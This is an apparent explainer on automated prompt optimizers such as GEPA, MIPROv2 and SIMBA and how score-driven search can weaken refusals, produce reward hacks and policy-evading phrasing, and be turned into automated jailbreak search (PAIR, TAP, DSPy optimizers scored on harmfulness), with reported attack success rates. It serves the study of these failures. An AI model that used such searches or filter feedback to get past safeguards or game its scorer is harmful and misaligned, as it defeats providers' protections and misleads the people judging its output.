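# Automated prompt optimizers and the unintended discovery of guardrail bypasses

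## How prompt optimizers and guardrails work

A prompt optimizer is a program that searches for instructions that raise a language model's score on a task. It changes only text, not the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The text is usually the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. Developers use optimizers because models respond differently to the same wording, and learning by hand what works for each model is slow. According to *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial from DSPy, a programming framework that includes several optimizers, Shopify moved a task from GPT-5 to a small Qwen model, optimized the prompt, and got a system about 75 times cheaper and twice as reliable.

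An optimizer keeps the wordings that score well, regardless of why. Some of them might get past a guardrail, which is anything a developer or provider puts in place to stop prohibited output. A bypass is a prompt or output that gets past a guardrail without satisfying its purpose. A jailbreak is a bypass that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Security researchers use the same search loop to look for jailbreaks on purpose. Ordinary developers worry instead that a search meant only to improve performance on a task may also find bypasses. Deliberate searches show which bypasses can be found, but not how often a search finds them by accident.

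### The parts of an optimization run

Suppose an online shop has a one-line system prompt for its support assistant and a few hundred past customer questions, and it wants a better prompt. The model that answers customers is the executor. A second model, the optimizer model, reads past attempts with their scores and writes the next version of the prompt. The optimizer model is often stronger than the executor. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B as executor and frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as optimizer models, because the optimizer model runs much less often and its quality matters more.

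The shop divides its past questions into training tasks, whose transcripts the optimizer model reads, and a validation set, which the program uses to compare candidate prompts. Both can be small. DSPy's general guidance is that 30 examples can already help and 300 is a better target, with a fifth for training and the rest for validation. The DSPy reference page for GEPA, the optimizer described below, instead recommends as much training data as possible and the smallest validation set that still resembles real use. Decagon, a company that builds customer-support agents, described a baseline run with 50 training examples, 50 validation examples and about 150 model calls. Sets of this size often miss rare requests. A type of message that makes up 1% of the shop's traffic has a 60% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50.

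The score is the number the optimizer tries to raise. If a task has a right answer, a few lines of code can compute the score. A support reply has no one right answer, so the shop would probably use a judge, a language model that grades outputs. The documentation of MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, describes a typical judge that reads a customer's question and a chatbot's response and checks whether the response is polite and respectful. Developers can tune the judge's own instructions to match human ratings, and MLflow does this by default with SIMBA, another prompt optimizer. Even after tuning, the judge only approximates true quality, which is how well the assistant does the job by the standard the shop cares about.

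### GEPA step by step

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), introduced by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), is the method behind much of the recent evidence on unintended behaviour.

1. GEPA picks a candidate from a pool of prompts. At the start the pool holds only the developer's original.
2. The executor works through a small batch of training tasks under that prompt, three at a time by default in DSPy. GEPA records the transcripts, including any reasoning and tool calls.
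3. The scoring function returns a number for each transcript and, if the developer wishes, a written comment. It might be a compiler's error message or a judge's explanation of a low grade.
4. The optimizer model receives the current prompt with the transcripts, scores and comments, and writes a revised prompt. If the system contains several prompts, GEPA normally revises them in rotation.
5. The executor repeats the same batch under the revised prompt. GEPA drops the revision if the average score has not improved.
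6. A revision that passes goes through the whole validation set. GEPA stores its score on every validation task and adds it to the pool.
7. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to the first step. GEPA does not simply pick the candidate with the highest average. It looks for candidates that achieve the best score on at least one validation task, discards any that another candidate matches or beats throughout, and draws one of the rest at random, with odds proportional to the number of tasks it leads. Some invented scores for the shop show the effect:

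| Prompt | Refund | Late parcel | New address | Angry customer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Prompt C ties for first place on refunds, but A is at least as good on every task, so GEPA drops C. It keeps B, which has the same average as C, because B is the best on address changes. It would next revise A with probability three in four and B with probability one in four. A prompt with a trick for one kind of task can therefore remain a candidate and pass the trick on to prompts revised from it, even if its average is mediocre. In a comparison on four benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues measured a gain of 12.4 points with this selection rule and 6.1 points when the program always revised the current best prompt.

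A short search can noticeably change a model's behaviour. With the small open model Qwen3 8B running the prompts, GEPA raised the average score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that, unlike GEPA, alters the model's weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 runs per benchmark, roughly six times as many as GEPA used on average. GRPO did better than GEPA on one of the six benchmarks, a mathematics competition.

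DSPy's tutorial on writing haiku clearly illustrates the kind of text that optimizers produce. The scoring function checked eight properties, including syllable counts, present tense, few adjectives and no verbatim repetition of the inputs. Optimization turned a one-sentence instruction into a long brief with ranked success criteria that included all eight properties in some form. In effect, the optimizer model had inferred the scoring criteria from the feedback. A small model's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that a larger model achieved without optimization. These scores can't establish whether the haiku were better as poems.

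### What the search maximizes

Written as a formula, the task is to find

s* = argmax over prompts s of (1/n) Σ r(M(s, xᵢ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tasks, M(s, xᵢ) is the executor's output on task xᵢ under prompt s, and r is the scoring function. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) stated the objective in nearly this form, as an expected score over tasks. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) extended it to systems with several prompts. Agrawal and colleagues add a limit on the number of runs.

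Safety affects this formula only if r includes it. If the shop scores only helpfulness and politeness, two prompts that do equally well on both are tied, even if one leads the assistant to give out another customer's address. The developer can add a safety term to r. DSPy's advice on scoring functions mentions safety as one possible component, along with correctness, latency and cost. One of GEPA's own benchmarks, PUPA, scores both answer quality and the protection of private information. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's combined score on it from 78.6 to 94.5.

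Even with such a term, the sum covers only the tasks in the set. If no task gives the assistant an occasion to disclose an address, the privacy term has the same value for every prompt and doesn't affect the choice. Other factors, such as the original prompt, the optimizer model's training, and any instructions the developer gives it about style or content, influence which prompts it proposes, but the score still determines which are kept.

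### MIPROv2, SIMBA and their predecessors

MIPROv2 first runs the system on training tasks and keeps high-scoring transcripts as worked examples for the prompt. A model then drafts a set of instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, those examples and a randomly chosen tip such as "be concise". Finally, a statistical model searches for the best combination of instructions and examples, learning from each trial which combinations look promising. By default, DSPy's implementation tests combinations on batches of 35 validation tasks and periodically runs the best on the full validation set. Unlike GEPA, which rewrites its prompts in response to failures, MIPROv2 cannot develop new wording to get around a particular obstacle, because it drafts its instructions before the search begins and the search receives only a score for each trial. Its worked examples can still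 cause problems, since Opsahl-Ong and colleagues assume that a high-scoring transcript is a correct one. A transcript that earned its score in some undesirable way would go into the prompt as an example to imitate.

SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent) concentrates on tasks where the executor is inconsistent. By default it takes 32 training tasks, runs each six times, and ranks them by the gap between the best and worst scores. DSPy's source code puts the largest gap first, although DSPy's *Optimizers*, a guide to choosing among the methods, describes these as the worst-scoring tasks. For tasks near the top of the ranking, SIMBA either adds a successful run to the prompt as an example or has a model write a new rule. Its changes should be easier to trace than GEPA's, because SIMBA patches a prompt while GEPA may rewrite it entirely. But SIMBA makes its final choice on the training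 tasks, with no separate validation set, so it is more likely to keep a rule that works only on those tasks.

These methods descend from two earlier ones. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from Zhou and colleagues, had a model guess the instruction behind a handful of inputs and outputs, then kept the guesses that scored best. It equalled or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks in one collection. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) followed a year later, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023). It gave the optimizer model a list of earlier prompts sorted by score and had it try to write a better one. Its most famous prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", brought the model PaLM 2-L to 80.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 71.8% for the best-known human phrasing, a gap that would be hard to predict from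 the wording alone. The optimizer model has received more information with each method: examples of the task in APE, past prompts with their scores in OPRO, and full transcripts with reasons for failure in GEPA.

### Readable prompts and gibberish

All the methods above use a language model to write prompts, so the prompts are in ordinary language and a reviewer can inspect them before deployment. The objective does not score readability, so an older family of methods, token-level search, can produce prompts that are not sentences in any language. It builds each prompt from individual tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text.

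*RLPrompt* (2022) builds prompts by reinforcement learning. Its best prompts were often gibberish, and many kept their effect on other models. Prompts from smaller models did as well or better on larger ones, but prompts from larger models did much worse on smaller ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar test with 100 mostly unintelligible prompts, each optimized on the open model Vicuna to do the same job as a readable one. GPT-4 rated how faithfully other models' responses answered the readable originals, and more than half of the prompts earned the top rating on every model except Claude 3 Haiku.

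Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that these strings consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in training data. They could also distinguish the strings from natural language using a small subset of the model's internal activations. This may help detect gibberish prompts, but a reviewer can't use it to learn what a particular string makes the model do.

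### The guardrails an optimizer meets

Rules in the prompt are the only guardrail an optimizer can edit. The shop's system prompt might include a rule against promising a refund before a human has approved it. The optimizer model can sharpen that rule, add an exception or leave it out when it rewrites the prompt. The developer can prevent this by keeping the rule in a separate block that the optimizer doesn't edit, but the new instructions around the block may still conflict with the rule.

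Trained refusals come from a tendency to decline certain requests, which the developer trains into the model. This tendency is stored in the executor's weights, which the optimizer cannot change. But whether a model refuses also depends on its whole input, so a different system prompt can make refusals more or less frequent. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that Claude models' own refusals arrive as standard text. During a run, the scoring function grades a refusal like any other answer. A judge that looks only for helpfulness will give a refusal a low score, whether it was an over-refusal (the refusal of a legitimate request) or what the developer wanted.

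A safety filter is a separate classifier that blocks inputs or outputs. Anthropic describes its own as AI systems that work alongside the model to detect and block dangerous uses. The optimizer can't edit a filter either, and the filter's interventions are easy to misread. When one of Anthropic's filters interrupts a response, the developer's program receives the text so far, a marker that the response ended in a refusal, and normally a policy category with a short explanation. The response technically counts as a success, so Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss the refusal. An optimization run with that flaw would pass the partial reply to the scoring function, and the optimizer model would try to fix what looks like a badly written answer. A developer who does catch the marker has to decide whether to forward the explanation as feedback. If they do, the optimizer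 model gets information about what triggered the filter and can word the next prompt accordingly.

Providers set terms of use in addition to technical guardrails. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit use of its services for "circumventing our safeguards" and for "unsolicited safety testing", and a customer who breaches them can lose access. Anthropic enforces its policy with automated systems and human review. An optimizer's score does not reflect these rules. OpenAI's first prohibition best fits deliberate attacks, and it is unclear how the company would treat a bypass that an optimizer found without being asked to. The second could affect a developer who wants to send prohibited requests to check whether a model still refuses them under a newly optimized prompt. The policy does not define "unsolicited", but OpenAI may grant specific partners exceptions,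 so it would be sensible to ask first.

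## Why a search for higher scores can find a bypass

Suppose the online shop optimizes its support prompt against a judge that rates helpfulness and politeness. If the new prompt tells the assistant to answer every message, the executor might help with something its developer trained it to refuse, which would be a jailbreak. The prompt might instead have the assistant end each reply with a warm assurance that the problem is solved, which earns a high rating whether or not it is. This is a reward hack, behaviour that raises the score without improving true quality. Or the assistant might get around the rule against promising unapproved refunds by telling customers to watch their bank account for good news. This is policy-evading phrasing, wording that passes a rule or filter while still conveying what the rule is meant to prevent.

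Biddulph and Carroll define reward hacking more narrowly, requiring true quality to fall. The wider definition is more useful to someone approving a prompt, because a 10-point gain in score with no gain in quality is misleading even if it does no harm.

One prompt can cause all of these problems at once, but different checks find them. A jailbreak may not show in the results if the tasks contain no prohibited requests. Grading the outputs independently of the score reveals a reward hack, but it can miss evasive wording unless the grader knows what the rule is for.

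### Selection without intent

An optimizer keeps whatever scores well, so it can find a bypass without looking for one or recognizing it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this selection can be enough to make a judge's rare mistakes common. Suppose each revision independently has a one-in-20 chance of containing a phrase that makes the executor refuse less often. A run of 60 revisions then has a 95% chance of producing at least one such phrase. If the phrase raises the score, the optimizer keeps it and builds later revisions on it.

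In practice the odds of finding a bypass may be higher, because the optimizer model reads the failures. When the transcripts show refusals with low scores, the obvious repair is to add an instruction against refusing, which for many tasks is ordinary debugging. The search can also find weaknesses that no transcript points to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an earlier paper by Wahi, describes a production system in which the optimizer discovered that the judge was sensitive to certain keywords, although nothing in the edit history had pointed to this. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observed something similar when training weights. Without instructions to exploit loopholes, their models rediscovered 61% of a set of regulatory loopholes that had since been closed.

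*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) measured how often prompt optimizers show such behaviour. Each prompt in its benchmark included constraints on the output, and the optimizers' only task was to produce prompts whose outputs satisfied them. TextGrad, an optimizer that improves prompts through written critiques, sometimes changed the constraints instead. For example, it turned a minimum of 50 sentences into exactly 65 and banned words that the original had allowed. A judge flagged changes of this kind in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from the paper's own method, PrefPO. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, so the absolute rates are probably too high and the difference between the two optimizers is more informative.

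In an early case from 2022, Zhou and colleagues used APE to write instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They selected instructions by testing them on 100 of the questions, using a fine-tuned language model to grade truthfulness. Some of the instructions scored very high on truthfulness by producing answers such as "No comment", which contain nothing false and almost no information. One instruction in the paper explicitly lets the model decline to answer. Nobody had asked for evasive answers, although the first candidates were variations on human-written instructions for the dataset.

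Zhou and colleagues also scored informativeness. With both measures in the score, APE's best instructions produced true and informative answers over 40% of the time, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt. In this case the score favoured declining to answer. A score that counts every refusal as a failure favours answering, which is more dangerous.

### Conditions that expose a run

Refusals lower the score under a helpfulness judge, and also under a scoring function that compares each answer with a correct one, so an optimizer can gain more by discouraging them when the executor refuses more of the training tasks. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Ordinary workloads contain fewer such requests, but customers who express distress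 can trigger more refusals. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added expressions of distress to harmless requests from safety benchmarks, and the share that got no substantive answer from Qwen3-8B rose from 5.7% to 22.9%. A support desk with many upset customers could therefore see more refusals than its developer expects.

A search is also more likely to find a bypass when its training tasks resemble requests that a guardrail blocks. A medical assistant has to discuss overdoses, and a programming assistant has to explain how to kill a Linux process. If a run includes many such tasks, a prompt that loosens refusals in general will score higher on them. Without such tasks, loosening refusals doesn't raise the score, although the search might still keep a prompt that does so by accident. Training on actual harmful requests is a more extreme case, and its effect depends on the score. *Are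 My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimizing on harmful requests alone raised the success rate of attacks by up to 18 percentage points with a correctness score, but did not raise it with a helpfulness score that also reflected safety.

A judge that responds to tone or vocabulary makes reward hacks more likely, because a prompt can change these more easily than it can improve the work. The judge's strictness also affects the prompts that optimization produces. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), strict judges led to restrictive prompts that were prone to overfitting, and lenient judges led to permissive ones. The paper recommends optimizing with lenient judges, because the resulting prompts transferred better to strict judges than prompts optimized with strict judges did to lenient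 ones. That advice concerns the quality of legal answers and may not carry over to refusals.

Finally, a run can select an unsafe prompt if selection doesn't include a safety test. *Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui et al., 2024) compared prompts from four optimizers that targeted only task performance. On a sentiment task, all four reached 93% or 94% accuracy, but their safety scores on 150 harmful requests ranged from 63% to 100%. Prompts with nearly equal task scores can therefore differ greatly in safety, though the published comparison omits the starting prompts and so can't establish that optimization made any prompt less safe.

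These conditions don't all have to hold. A judge that gives higher scores to flattery is enough for a reward hack, even if the executor never refuses anything. The optimizer is likely to weaken refusals when refusals lower the score, the tasks include requests that the executor wrongly refuses, and the selection process doesn't account for the resulting harm.

### A constructed example with 200 tasks

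The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 200 legitimate tasks. Under the original prompt, the executor solves 140, refuses 30 and answers 30 incorrectly, for a score of 70%. The optimizer model proposes two revisions. Prompt A explains a point that the executor kept misunderstanding and fixes 12 of the incorrect answers. Prompt B discourages refusals and gets the executor to solve 24 of the tasks it had refused. The developer also measures safety with a probe set, a collection of test requests kept out of the optimization. It contains 100 requests that the executor should refuse, and harmful compliance is the percentage of these that the executor fulfils.

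| Prompt | Solved | Wrongly refused | Answered wrongly | Score | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 30 | 30 | 70% | not needed here |
| A | 152 | 30 | 18 | 76% | 2% |
| B | 164 | 6 | 30 | 82% | 14% |

The optimizer keeps B because it compares only scores. Now suppose it subtracts λ points for every percentage point of added harmful compliance. The original prompt's rate affects A and B equally, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving 76 − 2λ for A and 82 − 14λ for B. A wins if 12λ > 6, or λ > 0.5.

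The developer has to choose the size of the penalty, λ. At λ = 0.5, one more harmful answer per 100 probes lowers the score as much as one more unsolved task per 200. Many developers would set the penalty far higher. On a spelling task from Sinha and colleagues, the single-metric optimizer PhaseEvo reached 72% accuracy and 41% on the safety test. Their own method, which ranks prompts by a weighted sum of the two measures, reached 61% and 93% with equal weights. Any penalty above about 0.21 points of accuracy per point of safety would rank the second prompt higher.

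All 200 tasks are requests that the assistant should answer, so the 24 recovered tasks are real improvements, and a reviewer who looked only at the task results would be right to prefer B. The harm comes from requests outside the set, because a general instruction not to refuse also applies to requests that the executor was right to refuse.

A narrower prompt would describe the kinds of request that the executor wrongly refused, explain why they are acceptable, and leave other refusals unchanged. Suppose such a prompt, C, recovers 18 refused tasks and has a harmful compliance of 3%. Its score is 79%, so B still scores higher without a penalty. With a penalty, C beats B when λ is above 0.27 and beats A when λ is below 3. But the search can select C only if the optimizer model proposes it, and a model that sees only the 30 refusals has little information about where to draw the line between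 requests to accept and requests to refuse.

There is some evidence that such prompts exist. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their 21 models (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.8% and 0.16%), whereas DeepSeek-R1-7B rarely refused harmless requests but complied with 30% of toxic ones. The two rates may be harder to separate within one model, though. Miao and colleagues studied this by altering a model's internal activations rather than its prompt. A general push away from refusal reduced over-refusal, but strong pushes also increased harmful compliance. When they reversed only the shift caused by emotional language, over-refusal on Qwen3-8B fell from 22.9% to 18.8% and harmful compliance did not rise.

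*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by optimizing a chatbot's prompt for mathematics under limits on harmful compliance, over-refusal and other measures. The starting prompt wrongly refused 22 of 128 harmless requests and complied with one of 128 harmful ones. The optimized prompt wrongly refused 10 and complied with none, with accuracy about three points lower. A variant of the method produced a prompt that wrongly refused 13 and complied with four harmful requests, which was within its 5% limit. Differences of a few requests could be due to chance, but a limit still allows a search to increase harmful compliance up to that limit.

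Dong and colleagues also explain why a fixed λ is hard to choose in advance. The cost that most needs attention can change with the model and the task, and even during a run. Their method, CAPO (Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization), therefore adjusts a separate weight for each cost:

new λ = λ + β(h − τ)

Here h is the leading prompt's measured value of the limited quantity, τ is the limit, and β sets the step size. The weight rises while the leading prompt exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of customer-service task and model, while GEPA with fixed, equal weights did so in one. The limits concerned tool use, handovers to humans and prompt length, not harmful requests.

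The update rule can temporarily favor a prompt that exceeds the limit, as prompts A and B show. With a 5% limit on harmful compliance and CAPO's usual settings (a starting weight λ of 1 and β of 4), A leads at first. Because A is three percentage points under the limit, λ falls by 0.12 each round and reaches 0.40 after five rounds. At that weight B leads, although its harmful compliance is nearly three times the limit. The next update raises λ by 0.36 and puts A back in front, but a run that relied only on the update rule and stopped before then would return B. Dong and colleagues' experiments include a separate check on whether candidates meet the limits, and this example shows why a developer needs one.

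### How far the score can move from true quality

Wahi's framework paper gives a more general account of the gap between score and quality. It compares three ways of raising a score: training a model's weights, selecting the best of several answers, and rewriting a persistent prompt. In each case the system starts with some behaviour π₀, meaning the probabilities it gives to every possible output on every task, and ends with another, π. In prompt optimization, π₀ is the executor under the original prompt and π is the same executor under the new one. The gap is

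g(π) = average score − average true quality

with both on the same scale. A large positive gap means that the score overstates how good the system is. Wahi proves a limit on how much optimization can change it:

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M·√(d/2)

M is the width of the range of possible scoring errors on a single output. If score and quality both run from 0 to 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2. The distance d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, averaged over the tasks. It is zero when the system behaves exactly as before, and it grows as the system more often produces outputs that used to be unlikely.

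The proof has two steps. First, when behaviour changes, the average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the total variation distance between the old and new behaviours. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two behaviours assign to the same set of outputs. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the total variation distance is at most √(d/2).

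In practice the guarantee is weak. With M = 2, a distance of only 0.02 allows the gap to change by 20 points, and guaranteeing a change of at most 5 points requires a distance of 0.00125 or less. Distance also adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 2 over a 200-token reply. At that distance, √(d/2) equals 1 and the bound rules out nothing.

A more important limitation for jailbreaks is that both the gap and the distance are averages over the tasks in use. The harmful probes in the constructed example are not among the 200 tasks, so the bound does not cover them. Two prompts could produce identical answers to every task, with a distance of zero, and still differ on every probe. To learn anything about refusals from d, a developer would have to include prohibited requests when measuring it.

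A system that stays closer to its original behaviour is not necessarily safer than one that moves further away. Wahi shows this with a system that has only three possible outputs. All three are equally worthless, so true quality is always 0, but the scoring function mistakenly gives the second output a 1. The score and its gap from true quality therefore both equal the probability of the second output.

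| Behaviour | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Distance from start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Farther | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Nearer | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The farther behaviour is about 20 times as distant as the nearer one, but it moves away from the scoring error and its gap shrinks. An optimizer would choose the nearer behaviour, which moves toward the error. Both results are within the bound. With M = 1, the bound allows the nearer behaviour's gap to change by 0.08, and it changes by 0.07. The farther behaviour's gap could change by up to 0.37 in either direction. The bound limits the size of the change, and the location of the error determines how much of the allowed change an optimizer can exploit.

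A second calculation in the paper, with five possible outputs, applies this to prompts. Wahi models prompting as an adjustment that can only tilt the output probabilities in one direction or its opposite, up to a maximum strength. This restriction helps when the scoring function overrates outputs that are rare at the start. True quality rises from 0.31 to 0.60, whereas choosing the best of many samples eventually lowers it to about 0.10. When the scoring function overrates the most common output, the same restricted adjustment lowers true quality to 0.04 while the score reaches 0.87. Real prompts need not follow this formula, but the result suggests that prompt optimization is riskiest when the bypass is something the executor already does readily. Language models ordinarily answer requests, so a prompt may need to change very little to make one answer more of them.

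Wahi declines to rank weights, selection and prompts by safety. A method that can produce every behaviour another method can has a worst possible gap at least as large. But a search over the larger set of behaviours may never find that worst case, while a prompt optimizer may reach a simple exploit in a few steps.

### Why a limit on edits does not limit behaviour

Some developers cap the number of edits an optimizer may make, or the amount of text it may add. Such a cap doesn't limit d, because the effect of a sentence depends on how the executor responds to it. Prompt B could differ from the original by a single sentence. Deleting the shop's rule about refunds counts as one edit, as does adding a page of advice on greetings, which might hardly matter. Choosing the best of n answers produces a distance of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 for four answers, but no comparable formula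 converts a count of edits into a distance.

Changes can also add up over a long run despite a cap. A limit of two new sentences per round permits 60 after 30 accepted revisions, and a single edit can replace a large block of text. Even a cap that kept d close to zero would not solve the problem in the three-output example, where the small movement was the harmful one.

PrefPO provides a rough empirical check. Singhal and colleagues tested a version that told the optimizer model to make only minimal changes. Its prompts grew to 2.2 times their original length on average, compared with 4.7 times for the standard version. The share the judge flagged for tampering with the constraints fell much less, from 37% to 31%.

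A cap still makes each revision easier to review and slows the copying of test-specific details into the prompt. Wahi recommends tracking total length, cumulative changes and any reuse of evaluation material and, where possible, measuring how behaviour shifts on an independent probe set.

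## What optimizers find when harm is the target

Security researchers look for jailbreaks with the same kind of program that developers use to improve prompts. One model proposes text, a target model responds to it, a judge grades the response, and the proposer reads the grades before its next attempt. Only the score and the tasks change. In the formula for prompt optimization, r measured how well the executor did a task. If J is a judge's rating of how harmful an answer is, the attacker's version is

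s* = argmax over prompts s of the average of J(x, M(s, x))

where x ranges over requests that the model should refuse. This is automated red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by attacking it. An ordinary optimizer needs no new code for the job, because it treats either score as a number to raise.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a "red" model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which the attacker model also revises its message. It reads its earlier attempts with the target's replies and scores, then rewrites the message, much as GEPA's optimizer model rewrites a prompt. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from *Tree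 of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), has the attacker write several variations at each step, discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and continues from those that score best. PAIR and TAP search for a user message that works for one request. A developer's optimizer searches for a system prompt that applies to every request, so the PAIR and TAP results are only indirect evidence of what it might find.

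### Three DSPy optimizers with a danger score

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) ran the more relevant test in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, presented that March at the student research workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA as DSPy supplies them to search for system prompts that would make a model give harmful answers.

The training set contained 150 requests, half from HarmfulQA and half from JailbreakBench, two public safety-testing datasets. GPT-5.1 scored each answer's danger from 0 to 1. A clear refusal scores 0, an answer that gives practical help in causing harm scores above 0.6, and one that gives detailed instructions scores above 0.9. The targets were two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, and two proprietary ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the mean danger scores.

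| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| After MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| After GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| After SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

All three optimizers raised the score of all four models. SIMBA produced the largest increase, raising Qwen3-8B from 0.090 to 0.792. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score in every row, but SIMBA still raised it more than sevenfold. SIMBA's searches were short, with batches of 16 requests and at most four steps.

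MIPROv2's result on Qwen3-8B is more surprising because the optimizer brought the model to 0.746 without being able to revise its instructions in response to refusals. Choosing well among prepared instructions and examples was apparently enough for a weakly defended model.

The scores are averages, and the paper doesn't report their distribution. Claude's 0.347 could mean that about a third of the requests drew fully harmful answers or that nearly every answer was borderline, which would be quite different problems for a developer.

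### Problems with the comparison

Shamsi and colleagues describe a consistent order among the optimizers, with SIMBA first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 third, and suggest that more aggressive optimization finds more unsafe behaviour. Their table only partly supports this. SIMBA leads on every model, but MIPROv2 beats GEPA on Llama 4 Maverick and, by 0.27, on Qwen3-8B.

The optimizers also ran at different settings. MIPROv2 used DSPy's "medium" configuration, GEPA used "light", and SIMBA had its own limits on batch size and steps. A difference in results between two optimizers could therefore come from the methods themselves or from how much each could search.

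Each combination of optimizer and model ran with a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. A ranking from one seed can easily be wrong. In *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, a blog post about a different kind of attack, Ahamed (2026) found that the optimizer that looked most secure with one seed was the least secure on average over three.

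The starting prompt is a bigger problem for interpreting the increases. It told the model always to answer, which already favored the optimizers' goal. The first row of the table therefore reflects both that instruction and the model's own readiness to answer, and readers can't separate the two without results from a neutral system prompt.

This matters most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which began at 0.645, above the highest score any optimizer reached on Claude or Llama. Optimization added at most 0.129, so most of the danger was present before the search started. The paper's statement that the proprietary models had stronger baseline safety is true of Claude but not of Gemini.

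GPT-5.1 steered the search and graded the result. Shamsi and colleagues chose it because it was from a different model family than any of the targets, which avoids one source of bias. An optimizer could still find answers that GPT-5.1 overrates. The researchers read a random sample of 25 answers and agreed with the danger scores, but even if all 25 scores were correct, the error rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

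Chao and colleagues measured such errors by comparing six automated judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 100 responses. The best judge, GPT-4, agreed with the humans 88% of the time and wrongly flagged 16% of the responses that were not jailbreaks. GPT-5.1 is newer and probably a better judge. Errors of this size could explain Claude's rise of 0.057 under MIPROv2, but could hardly explain Qwen's rise of 0.70 under SIMBA.

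Finally, the paper mentions an evaluation set but doesn't describe any split between it and the 150 training requests, so the scores may come from requests used in training. *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It used GEPA to attack agents running on GPT-5.4, and the success rate was 22.0% on tasks used in the search, 11.5% on rewordings of those tasks and 5.4% on new tasks. Those attacks also had to get through a selection step that doesn't apply to system prompts, so Shamsi and colleagues' scores would not necessarily fall as much on new requests. But a drop of this size shows why a separate test set is needed.

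### Attacks on newer models

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Researchers have kept running automated attacks on current models and report success rates from about 5% to 100%. The rates vary partly because researchers counted successes differently.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the strictest count. Franco ran TAP against three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, called the answer harmful. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Robustness did not improve with each release, although Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. In the original TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues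 reported a 90% success rate against GPT-4, but they used different requests and judges, so the drop to single digits can't all be attributed to better safety training.

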